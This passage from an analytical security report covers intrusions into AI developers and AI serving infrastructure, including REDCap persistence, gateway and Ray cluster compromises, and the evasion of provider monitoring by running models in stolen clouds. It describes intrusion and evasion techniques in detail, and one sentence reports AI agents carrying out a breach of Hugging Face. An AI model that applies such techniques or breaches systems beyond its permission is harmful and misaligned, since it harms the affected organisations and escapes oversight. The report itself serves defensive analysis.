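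Individual incidents are a poor guide to how long spies go undetected. The 11-day figure for LiteLLM, for example, comes from an intruder who drew attention by publishing a malicious release. A spy who only wanted to read prompts or collect keys would not have done that.

Until someone publishes a figure for AI systems, the espionage cases are probably a better guide than the 14-day median to how long a spy would go undetected in one. Companies that serve models also use network appliances and virtual machines, where an intruder can hide just as well as at a law firm. The comparison is weaker for theft of a leading model's weights, which are much harder to move unnoticed than a few people's email.

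## State-linked espionage against AI developers and their suppliers

Unlike the BRICKSTORM break-ins, a more recent case is known to involve AI models, though the intruders brought the models with them. It appears in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report published on 8 September about how hackers use and attack AI. The intruders had broken into organisations' cloud accounts, and they installed and ran AI models there. Google suspects UNC6508, a group that it links to China. ("UNC" is short for "uncategorised", Google's label for a set of related intrusions that it hasn't matched to a known group.)

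The intruders used open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), running the models inside the victims' clouds kept the intruders' prompts away from the monitoring that commercial providers apply. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, adds that the victims also supplied the computing power, and that detection then depended more on the victims' own cloud security. The case is some evidence that intruders want other people's hardware partly to escape a provider's records, an idea that would otherwise rest mostly on inference.

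This support is weak, because neither account names the victims or the models, or explains why UNC6508 is suspected, how long the models ran or what they did. An intruder could use a model on the victim's machines to read thousands of documents and pick out the few worth stealing. Far less data would then need to be copied across the network, which would make the theft harder to detect, but there are no reports of UNC6508 doing this. Ticong notes that research institutions already use a lot of computing, so an extra workload may be easy to overlook. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

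If the suspicion is right, a spy group hijacked computing power, which is different from spying on an AI developer. Google's September findings also include a case where AI was used only as a tool. According to SiliconANGLE, an espionage group allegedly linked to China used Google's Gemini model to design a system to automate the early steps of a break-in. The group never got beyond trying to build it, and Google disabled the assets the group was using.

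### More than a year inside research networks

UNC6508's earlier activity is much better documented. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes Google's investigation of break-ins at organisations in the United States and Canada. The targets included hospitals, universities, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators. The group repeatedly attacked servers running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys.

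The group broke into one medical research institution in September 2023. Google couldn't confirm how the group got in. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running beside the current one, and Google saw the group looking for these old versions at several organisations. An organisation that had installed every update could therefore still have had a vulnerable copy on the same server.

Three months later the group installed INFINITERED, a program written for REDCap, and hid it in the file that carries out upgrades. Upgrading an application normally replaces its files and removes whatever an intruder has added to them. But whenever an administrator installed a new version of REDCap, INFINITERED copied itself into the new files, so the group kept its access.

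INFINITERED also recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in. It encrypted them and stored them among REDCap's session records, where the group could collect them later. More than a year after the break-in, the group used the stolen passwords to log in to an administrator account in the institution's wider network, because the same credentials were valid in both places. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, or using a separate password for the administrator account, could have kept the group from getting beyond the REDCap server.

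Many office email services let administrators write rules that act on messages containing certain words. The group then used the administrator account to create such a rule, named "Patroit" (the group's misspelling), which secretly sent a copy of each matching message to a Gmail account. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, the rule searched for nearly 150 keywords and other terms. The group didn't have to log in again to keep receiving messages. Resetting the administrator's password would have left the rule in place, so Ticong advises victims to also look for unfamiliar forwarding rules. Google eventually disabled the Gmail account.

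Google observed activity at this institution until November 2025, about 26 months after the break-in. The dwell time is uncertain, because Whitsell and colleagues write that the group went undetected for more than a year but don't say when anyone first noticed it. Press accounts of "a year" and of a "multiyear" campaign are therefore compatible, since the first refers to the minimum time before detection and the second to the whole period of activity.

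The search terms covered military strategy, Indo-Pacific command operations, drones, hacking programmes, medical research and artificial intelligence, and included the email addresses and phone numbers of particular people. Google concluded from the spelling mistakes that somebody maintained the list by hand. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. If somebody added the term because of the outbreak, the list was still being updated 22 months after the break-in.

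AI was one interest among many in the June account. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, which covers the September report, goes further, describing a campaign that specifically targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions. Still, the victims in both accounts are research institutions. The published evidence shows that the group searched their email for AI material, but not that it obtained a model or reached a company that builds leading ones.

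Google has "high confidence" that one group, UNC6508, carried out these break-ins, because they shared infrastructure, used INFINITERED on REDCap servers and hit similar targets. Its case that the group works in China's interest is weaker and rests on the group's priorities matching those of earlier Chinese state espionage. Luke McNamara, an analyst at Google, told Reuters that the methods also broadly fit Chinese-linked hacking over many years. The evidence for a link to China is circumstantial, which is common in this field, partly because such groups hide where they are. UNC6508 used only US internet addresses, including that of a hijacked home or office router, to open the Gmail account and log in as the administrator, so a check for logins from abroad would have found nothing unusual. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, which noted that Beijing regularly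 denies carrying out or condoning illegal hacking.

### What CrowdStrike's percentages measure

The *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) covers the whole technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026. CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector to groups linked to China, whose names in its reports end in PANDA.

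The 58% is a share of state-sponsored intrusions, so it excludes crime. Criminals carried out 65% of what CrowdStrike calls hands-on-keyboard operations against technology firms, in which a person works inside the victim's systems instead of relying on automated malware. States can therefore account for at most 35%. CrowdStrike attributes 47% of the state-sponsored operations to one North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which places fraudulent IT workers like those in Mandiant's figures. All other state-linked groups, including the Chinese ones, therefore account for at most about 19% of all hands-on-keyboard operations against technology firms.

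The 58% and 47% figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. CrowdStrike must count targeted intrusions differently from hands-on-keyboard operations, and readers who compare the two figures directly will misread at least one of them. The percentages also don't show how many intrusions there were, since 58% could be 29 of 50 state-sponsored intrusions or 290 of 500.

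CrowdStrike also reports a password-spraying campaign by MURKY PANDA, in which the group tried a few likely passwords on many accounts so that no single account received enough wrong guesses to lock. In its blog post, CrowdStrike says the group sprayed passwords "against" more than 340 organisations in various sectors, most of them American. In its press release, it says the campaign "impacted" more than 340 US-based entities, which could suggest that the attempts did some damage. CrowdStrike does not say in either document how many organisations the group got into or what it did there.

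WARP PANDA is closer to the kind of intruder this report covers. According to CrowdStrike, it repeatedly exploited flaws at North American technology companies and kept lasting access. CrowdStrike has elsewhere tied this group to BRICKSTORM, so some of these intrusions may be the same ones that Google and CISA have described under different names, rather than separate campaigns.

None of these numbers is specific to AI. "Technology" covers a huge range of businesses, and the blog post and press release don't give a separate figure for AI developers or name any as victims. An AI laboratory's security team can't use these numbers to work out how often state-linked groups attack laboratories, how often they succeed or how long they stay in a network.

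The two texts also differ in how firmly they connect the attacks to AI. The press release is headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". In the blog post, CrowdStrike writes only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", reasoning from China's aim of technological self-sufficiency. The published details support only the cautious version. CrowdStrike has a reason to prefer the bolder one because it sells protection against these groups, but it also sees many intrusions that outsiders don't. Neither text includes a reply from China.

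CrowdStrike reports that Chinese groups break into technology firms partly to reach the systems of those firms' customers. AI developers are exposed to such attacks because they rent machines, buy software and hire contractors. A spy who controls one of those suppliers might never have to attack the developer directly, and the developer's own logs might record only what looks like normal activity by a trusted partner. SUNRISE PANDA, another group in the report, takes a similar indirect approach by attacking technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, particularly their email servers, which may give it access to government correspondence.

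### Spies who pose as AI insiders

Some of the best-documented AI-related spying targets people who write about AI. On 1 October 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that a group it calls TA419 had targeted people at think tanks, universities and law firms who work on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) recounts the findings from reports by Reuters and CNN.

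In February, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July the group used the names of Lynne Parker, a former senior technology official at the White House, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. It invited experts to join an AI policy panel that didn't exist or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick the recipient into giving up a password. The targets included Alex Engler, another former White House official.

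Fewer than ten people received these approaches. Proofpoint thinks the targets were chosen out of interest in how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. The senders used Anthropic's name as a lure, which didn't require access to Anthropic's systems. Stan doesn't report that any recipient gave up a password, so there is no known period of access to measure.

Proofpoint bases the link to China on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets, all of which it considers typical of Chinese espionage. This is somewhat broader evidence than the choice of targets alone, though other groups can copy tools and rent servers in the same places. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. Proofpoint says TA419 has been attacking American and Japanese think tanks, universities, law firms and defence companies since at least 2025, and expects the impersonations to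 continue.

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, another suspected Chinese group, had emailed malware to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said its defences kept the emails out of employees' work accounts.

### The OpenAI forum and the Google engineer

An intruder broke into OpenAI in early 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The newspaper's sources said the intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. How long the intruder had access isn't public.

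This case often appears in lists of espionage against AI laboratories, but nobody has publicly attributed it to a state. OpenAI's executives believed that the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI. They also did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

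The intruder learned something about OpenAI's designs from the forum without accessing a model, which illustrates why research secrets are easier to take than weights. Employees need somewhere to talk about their work, and the record of those conversations is small, readable and open to many people.

Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who worked on the company's supercomputing data centres, copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. According to the US Justice Department, he pasted material from Google's documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which kept Google from noticing straight away. The files described Google's AI chips, the systems that connect them and the software that makes thousands of them work together to train and run models. This information would help someone build the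 machines that models run on, though the files did not contain a model's weights.

While still employed by Google, Ding took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. Google did not find most of the uploads until around the beginning of 2024, roughly 19 months after they began, when it searched the history of his network activity. Ding's job gave him access throughout that time, whereas a hacker would have needed malware or a stolen password to keep it.

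A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. Prosecutors had to prove their case to a jury while the defence challenged it, which a security company doesn't have to do when it attributes an intrusion. Economic espionage in American law means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The verdict is therefore evidence of what Ding intended or knew, but it doesn't establish that the Chinese government recruited or directed him.

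### Reading a thin record

None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, or a state-linked group known to have spent months in the systems that serve such a model. Such thefts and intrusions may be rare or may never have happened, or the victims may not have noticed them or told anyone.

Some accusations of theft shouldn't count here. A distiller doesn't enter the developer's network, though Google describes unauthorised distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, and headlines about China "stealing" American AI often refer to it. Likewise, the suspected state-sponsored groups in Anthropic's September 2026 account were users of Claude. A developer can see such misuse in its own service's traffic, regardless of how well it would detect a spy in its internal systems.

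In the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, extortionists stole models, prompts, source code and related research from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe, and threatened to publish them. SiliconANGLE describes one healthcare company that lost a proprietary model along with its drug research. These thefts come to light because extortionists have to contact their victims. A government that had copied a model would have strong reason to keep it secret, so criminal thefts are heavily overrepresented among the known cases.

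The absence of public reports is strong evidence against an intrusion only if a real intrusion would probably become public. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a state-linked group has or hasn't had long-term access to a leading developer. If victims discover 60% of such intrusions and one discovery in three becomes public, the public would hear of 20% of them. Hearing nothing should then lower this person's estimate only from 50% to about 44%. If the public would hear of 90% of such intrusions, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

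These percentages are made up, but there is some evidence about the real ones. The median dwell time of 122 days for espionage would suggest that victims find most intrusions within a year or two, but it leaves out the intrusions nobody ever finds, and the groups in this section are good at hiding. UNC6508 kept its access to one institution for more than a year, even though the institution was installing software upgrades. Leading AI developers may watch their networks more closely than a hospital does, which would shorten an intruder's stay, but they may also attract more capable intruders.

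The evidence suggests more clearly that companies keep intrusions, or the names of victims, from the public. OpenAI kept a known intrusion from the public and the FBI for over a year. Google told UNC6508's victims privately and published its findings without naming them. CrowdStrike also doesn't name the technology companies where WARP PANDA kept its access. An AI developer could be among the unnamed victims in several published reports, so the absence of a named laboratory is weak evidence that none was breached. American breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a private company might not have to tell its customers about the theft of research notes or a model.

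On the other hand, the OpenAI intrusion became public about 15 months after the staff meeting, because some of the few hundred people who knew about it talked to a reporter. The theft of an entire leading model would be a much bigger story, and it would be surprising if many employees at a laboratory knew of one for years and nobody talked. This argument doesn't apply if the company never noticed the theft or kept it within a small security team.

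*(A few hundred is an estimate.)*

OpenAI employed roughly that many people in early 2023, and its executives described the intrusion at a meeting for the whole staff.

The absence of public signs of theft is also better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. Criminals who had a leading model would probably try to sell it or demand money for it, so the lack of any such offer is fairly good evidence that they don't have one. A company that built a product on stolen weights would risk someone recognising the original model from the product's answers. A government that used a stolen model only on its own closed network would face much less risk of exposure, although it would first have to copy terabytes out of the developer's systems unnoticed.

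An intruder who only reads users' prompts or a research team's messages leaves far less evidence, because this doesn't require moving much data or produce anything that outsiders could recognise. The victim may never see an effect it can trace to the theft. A lack of known cases is therefore almost no evidence that this kind of spying is rare.

The strongest reason to think that little has happened is that state-linked groups have easier options. Distillation provides much of a released model's ability without a break-in. Open-weight models were apparently good enough for whoever installed them in the clouds that Google investigated. TA419 could look for information on American AI policy in outside experts' email, and Ding collected Google's designs as an employee. But none of these methods gives access to an unreleased model or to other people's conversations, so a government that wanted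 either would still have a reason to break into a laboratory.

Each of the two readings probably holds for part of the field. Stealing a complete leading model is difficult and likely to leave traces, so the lack of a known case is some evidence that it has not happened. Quiet access to a developer's messages, research or user traffic is easier to obtain and harder to detect. In the OpenAI case, an intruder got part of the way there, and the public did not learn of it for more than a year. A developer would be wrong to treat the lack of reported cases as a sign that nobody is reading its internal traffic.

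## Break-ins at AI gateways, workflow servers and compute clusters

Investigators have found intruders in AI serving systems, some of whom had prepared to stay, but no state-linked group is known to have kept long-term access to the systems that serve a leading AI model. In August 2026 Microsoft described three break-ins, at a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow retrieval server and a Kestra workflow server. It didn't name the victims or the intruders, or say how long the intruders stayed. But Microsoft had records of the programs that ran on each server, so its account is unusually detailed about what the intruders looked for and how they meant to keep their access.

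### The LiteLLM gateway

The victim was an organisation that used LiteLLM's software, so this case is separate from the October break-in at the company that makes it. The gateway held credentials including provider keys and its database password.

The intruders first read the settings of the running program. Operators often supply keys and passwords this way when they start a gateway, and an intruder who controls the program can read them. The code picked out everything that looked like a credential and sent it to an outside server. It could send data in three ways, so it could try another if the victim's network rules blocked one.

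One setting contained the address and password of the gateway's database, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The intruders used these to log in and copy the records of the models and the substitute keys, then sent the copy out in small encoded pieces. An alarm triggered only by large transfers would probably have missed this.

The intruders also wanted the machine's computing power. They tuned its processor for mining cryptocurrency and ran commands to delete any scheduled tasks that rival miners had left.

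To keep their access, the attackers added a login key to a service account and set up scheduled tasks and hidden programs that restarted themselves. They gave these programs names that resembled ordinary system services, and marked files as unchangeable so that a simple attempt to delete them would fail. Removing only the miner would have left several ways back in, and even a thorough cleaning of the machine would not have cancelled the stolen keys.

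Microsoft has "high confidence" that the intruders "likely" got in through the part of the gateway that was open to the internet. It is less certain how, saying only that the evidence is consistent with a known combination of two flaws. One, in LiteLLM itself, lets a logged-in user run commands on the server through a test function. The other, in the web framework Starlette, can let a request bypass the login check. Together they could let someone without a login take control of an unpatched gateway. Open Source For You, a trade magazine, reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai demonstrated the combination and that CISA has listed the LiteLLM flaw as actively exploited. These reports make Microsoft's explanation more plausible but don't confirm it for this gateway.

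### The RAGFlow retrieval server

RAGFlow searches a company's documents and stores the settings for each model provider, including the API key. Users can add or change providers as they work.

The intruders added hidden code to RAGFlow's start-up to capture keys as users entered them. The code hooked into the function that saves provider settings. When a user added a provider, the function worked as usual, but the code also sent the intruders the key, the provider and model names, and the address for sending requests. If the transfer failed, the code suppressed the error, so the user saw nothing unusual. Microsoft lists keys for OpenAI, Azure, Anthropic and Gemini among those the code could capture.

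This defeats a common defence against stolen keys, which is to replace them often. On the altered RAGFlow server, the intruders received each new key when the owner typed it in. A company that suspected a leak and immediately changed all its keys would have given away the new ones too. It has to remove the hidden code before replacing the keys.

The hidden code could capture only keys entered after the intruders installed it, so a company that had set up one provider a year earlier and never changed the settings might have lost no keys this way. An intruder who can run code on the server may have other ways to read older keys, but Microsoft doesn't report that these intruders did so.

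The altered files would survive a restart, but not a rebuild from a clean image, unless the operator had stored them outside the container. The intruders also left a login key inside the container. Microsoft isn't sure how long the key would have been useful, because that depends on how the operator had set up the container and its storage.

Microsoft saw no mining software on this server and no live remote-control session. The intruders' code ran the installation automatically in a few steps. Nothing slowed the server down afterwards, and the hidden code had to contact the outside only when someone changed a provider's settings, which in many companies might happen a few times a year. Microsoft writes that it saw "resource monetization" across the three cases, but that doesn't fit its own account of RAGFlow, where the intruders collected credentials and left the hardware alone. They may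 still have planned to make money by using or selling the keys.

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders probably came in through the RAGFlow application, which was open to outsiders. It has low confidence about which flaw they used, or whether they used one at all, because the suspected functions all run in the same program and Microsoft's monitoring recorded only what the program did, not which function did it. Several known flaws could explain the break-in. Two let a logged-in user insert code into a template, one lets an attacker overwrite files through the document reader, and another lets code escape RAGFlow's sandbox. Fixing only one of these flaws may therefore not close the route the intruders used.

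Several days before the intruders ran any code, an outsider got the server to fetch a web address belonging to a service that testers and attackers use to check whether a server will make such requests. Anyone who had noticed the request would have had a few days to act before the server started leaking keys.

### The Kestra workflow server

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders probably entered Kestra through a specific flaw that lets anyone create and run a workflow on the server without logging in. This is Microsoft's firmest statement about a flaw in any of the three cases, but in its overview of the case it is more cautious and treats the flaw as relevant background.

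The server's most valuable asset was a connection to Docker, the software that managed the containers on the machine. The intruders used this connection to read the other containers' settings and any credentials stored there. This didn't require a flaw in the programs running in those containers, because the operator had given the workflow server the ability to inspect them.

They then downloaded a mining program, renamed it and ran it in the background. Later they used another workflow to collect more data. Its script ran without being saved as a separate file, and it put its results in Kestra's own data store, among the records of legitimate workflows. An investigator who searched the disk for suspicious files might have missed both the script and the stolen data.

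The intruders did less here to keep their access than at the LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft counts the miner as a form of persistence because it kept running after the intruders' session closed, but reports no new login key or altered start-up code. The intruders may not have needed either, since they could probably have come back through the same login flaw until it was fixed.

Microsoft lists one internet address as the source of scans against several of the targeted AI systems, so the cases may be connected, but it doesn't attribute them to a group. The attacks also aren't confined to Microsoft's customers. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the security company Wiz, describes sustained attacks on its decoy servers, which were set up to look like LiteLLM and other AI software. The attackers had adapted their tools to the inner workings of each program. Decoys show that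 attacks continue, but they are a poor guide to how long an intruder would stay in a real victim's systems.

### ShadowRay

Attacks on Ray provide better evidence of how long intruders stay. Ray is an open-source program that divides AI work among a group of machines, called a cluster. Companies use it to train and serve models, including ones too large for a single machine. Users send jobs to a Ray cluster through a control page called the dashboard. Until late 2025 Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could connect to the dashboard could run any code on the cluster.

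In March 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, reported that attackers had been exploiting Ray's missing login for months, a problem it called ShadowRay. Ray keeps a history of the jobs it runs, and many of the compromised clusters still listed the attackers' jobs. The oldest trace Oligo found was a remote-control session from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the missing login entered the public list of known vulnerabilities. Oligo says some machines were compromised for at least seven months. The period from 5 September to the end of March is slightly shorter than that, but still far longer than the two-week median in Mandiant's investigations.

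The number of victims is less certain. Oligo's headline refers to thousands of compromised servers, while its text reports hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024. The two counts are compatible if most of Oligo's thousands were machines inside clusters and only one machine per cluster was visible from outside. Some owners may also have closed their dashboards after reading the news. But Censys counted machines that an attacker could have entered, whether or not anyone had, so its figure gives little support to the idea that thousands of separate Ray installations had been broken into.

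Oligo found the compromised clusters at medical companies, video-analytics firms and universities, among others. The machines held passwords for live databases and credentials for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. They also held tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which a thief could have used to replace a company's models with altered ones. On one cluster, Oligo could see a model answering a user's question in real time. An attacker with the same access could have read the conversation and perhaps changed the question or the answer.

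Most of this describes what the attackers could have taken. The traces they left on the clusters show a narrower set of actions, including opening remote-control sessions, copying files of scrambled passwords and installing mining software. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a public mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds.

Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. That figure reflects how expensive AI hardware is. Renting a single machine from Amazon cost up to $858,480 a year at the time. The estimate doesn't measure what the attackers earned or the victims lost.

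MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo published its findings in March 2024, so the end date probably doesn't mean that the attacks stopped then.

### From GitLab to GitHub

In early November 2025, Oligo's researchers found attackers exploiting the missing login again. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes the new campaign to different attackers, who called themselves IronErn440.

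These attackers kept their programs on GitLab, a site where developers store and share code. Every 15 minutes, infected machines downloaded the latest version and ran it. This let the attackers change their methods on all the machines at once, and a victim who deleted the malware but overlooked the scheduled download would soon be reinfected.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account there within two hours. The campaign was still active when Lumelsky and Elbaz published their report on 18 November.

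The takedowns interrupted the supply of new code but left the clusters open to attack. The attackers could send the clusters another job that pointed to the new address. They had also disguised some of their programs as system services and, on at least one machine, added their own login key to the administrator's account. Closing an attacker's account on a code-sharing site doesn't remove those programs or the key.

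Lumelsky and Elbaz think the operation may have begun in September 2024, about 14 months before they found it. They don't say that the attackers controlled any one cluster for all that time. One remote-control session they saw had been open for 22 hours.

The attackers took some care to avoid notice. Their code measured the size of each cluster and then took about 60% of it, which left the owner enough capacity to keep working. On a cluster of more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent, the mining ran 60% of the cluster at full power. In another case, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics chips as idle while a hidden miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory.

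The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to send their code to every machine in a cluster. They also used infected clusters to search the internet for other clusters, so the operation could spread without a central scanner that defenders might block. Several criminal groups were competing for the same hardware, and the attackers stopped other groups' mining programs, blocked their connections and changed firewall rules to keep them from returning. In one case they used a tool that overloads other computers with connections, possibly to attack a rival's mining operation.

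Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that the attackers used a language model to write some of their code, because it was full of explanatory comments and unnecessary messages. Microsoft noticed similar traits in the code from its three cases but draws no conclusion about how the intruders produced it.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers took computing power and also stole credentials that gave full control of a database behind a live application. The attackers could also see the models on the compromised machines, the application's code and the requests that users sent. One server had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive with years of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say it would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe for an archive of that size. They say the attackers could have stolen the models, but they don't report seeing anyone copy them.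 Many companies' own models are far smaller than a leading developer's, so their size would protect them much less from theft.

Lumelsky and Elbaz give both "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000" as the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet. They confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys that other researchers had set up, so neither figure is a count of victims. The growth since the first campaign is also unclear, because they put the earlier total at "a few thousand" but describe the increase as tenfold. A tenfold increase would imply about 20,000 earlier servers.

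### The dispute over Ray's missing login

Anyscale, which develops Ray, responded in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) to five vulnerabilities that researchers had reported. It fixed four of them but said that the fifth, the missing login, was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone allowed to reach the dashboard is already allowed to run code. The owner therefore has to protect the cluster from outside, by keeping untrusted machines from connecting to it. Anyscale had considered adding a login but worried that users would rely on it and neglect to isolate their clusters. It accepted, however, that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add one as an extra layer of protection.

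Berenice Flores Garcia works for Bishop Fox, one of the security firms that had reported the problem. In Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, she said Anyscale considered the reports irrelevant because it didn't intend Ray for use outside a strictly controlled network. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, still marks the problem as "Disputed" and includes the company's objection.

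Oligo responds that many people don't run Ray the way its developers intended, partly because the instructions misled them. It found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, encouraged users to make the dashboard available on every network connection, which can include the internet. Industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the function that accepts jobs. Many security scanners also skip entries labeled "disputed", as this one was, and owners who did learn of the problem had no fixed version to install.

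After Oligo's first report, TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* quoted Anyscale as saying it had received no reports of exploitation. Anyscale later acknowledged that Oligo had presented evidence of attacks on some "misconfigured" clusters, and released a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. It warned that a clean result doesn't guarantee that a cluster is unreachable, because the tool can't detect every way a company's network might redirect traffic. Clusters that Anyscale runs for paying customers already required a login.

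Anyscale added the promised login to Ray two years after the original dispute. It announced the feature in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), three days after Oligo's report on the second campaign, and called it "a missing layer" in Ray's security. When the check is on, every machine and user needs a shared token, a kind of long password, to connect. Saglam wrote that the check would be on by default, but it was off by default in Ray 2.52.0, the first version to include it.

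VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treated that default as a new vulnerability and rated it 9.3 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE programme then rejected the entry, saying it wasn't a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's own security model and conflicted with the disputed entry from 2023. The rejection upheld Anyscale's definition of a vulnerability, though the company had conceded much of the criticism of Ray's design.

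In August 2026 CISA listed a different Ray flaw as one that attackers were exploiting, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to a copy of Ray on the developer's own computer, even if that computer was inside a company's private network. The developer only had to open the page. Ray version 2.52.0 had already fixed the flaw, and a token would also have blocked the attack. Saglam now describes isolation and authentication as "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other".

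Ray's documentation says that version 2.59 turns tokens on by default for local clusters and version 2.61 does so for every cluster. Before 2.61, anyone running a cluster across several machines has to turn them on. According to Ray's development documentation, the tokens never expire, and Ray stores them as plain text. A thief who copies one could use it for as long as the cluster runs.

Anyscale was right that a login can't replace a closed network, and the owners who ignored its warnings share the blame. Its fear that a login would give owners false confidence looks weaker in hindsight, because thousands of them left their clusters open with no login at all. The attackers in both campaigns found clusters by searching the internet for dashboards that accepted jobs from anyone. Requiring a token by default would probably have kept them out of most of those clusters.

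### Criminal motives and the possible use to a spy

These cases show that intruders establish lasting access to the systems that serve AI models. Their apparent motives are mostly criminal. Miners appeared at the LiteLLM gateway, on the Kestra server and in both Ray campaigns, and stolen provider keys can be resold. The RAGFlow intruders are harder to classify, because a criminal, a spy or someone distilling a model could use a steady supply of fresh keys.

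Miners are also easier to find than spies. Mining takes a lot of computing power and requires regular contact with an outside pool, which let Oligo look up one attacker's position on a public leaderboard. Somebody who entered through the same open dashboard and only read files would leave much less to notice. The cases therefore can't show how many of the quieter intruders were spies.

OpenAI's AI agents carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. It doesn't belong with these cases because it wasn't espionage and the agents didn't stay long.

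None of the reports describes a spy using the kind of access that criminals gained, so the possible uses given here are inferences. At a gateway, a spy could read the prompts and answers of every connected application. On the RAGFlow server, the intruders' hidden code ran inside the program that handles documents and questions, so similar code could probably have copied the documents and questions instead of keys. A spy on a Ray cluster could follow users' conversations as they happened or copy a company's models and training data. The credentials on the Kestra server could have given a spy access to other systems unrelated to AI.

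A spy would also have reasons to avoid these servers. Any attacker can find an open dashboard, and the groups that competed for Ray clusters shut down unfamiliar programs and blocked the route they had used to get in. A quiet intruder could lose access that way, or get caught when the owner noticed another attacker's miner. Spies also usually want information from particular organisations, which may not have left a dashboard open. They might do better to buy credentials that criminals had already stolen, though this is again an inference.

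Criminal activity could also hide espionage. A company that finds a cryptocurrency miner may remove it, treat the incident as theft of electricity and computing time, and never check what else was on the machine. At the LiteLLM gateway, an owner who only removed the miner would have overlooked a stolen database password and every provider key the gateway held.

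## Lasting access through software packages and altered models

An intruder can still get in through software the operator installs, even if the operator has closed every open dashboard. A model server depends on many packages, which are pieces of other people's software that the operator downloads from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Someone who publishes a malicious version of a popular package gets it onto every machine that installs that version. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise.

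A malicious package can also survive a server rebuild, which would remove much of what intruders usually leave behind. Operators rebuild from a recipe that lists the software to install. If the recipe specifies the newest version of a package and that version is malicious, the rebuild puts the malware on a clean machine. "Pinning" each package to an exact version helps, unless the pinned version is the malicious one. Some companies also keep their own copies of packages or build new server images on top of old ones, so they may keep installing a bad version after the registry has removed it.

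### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

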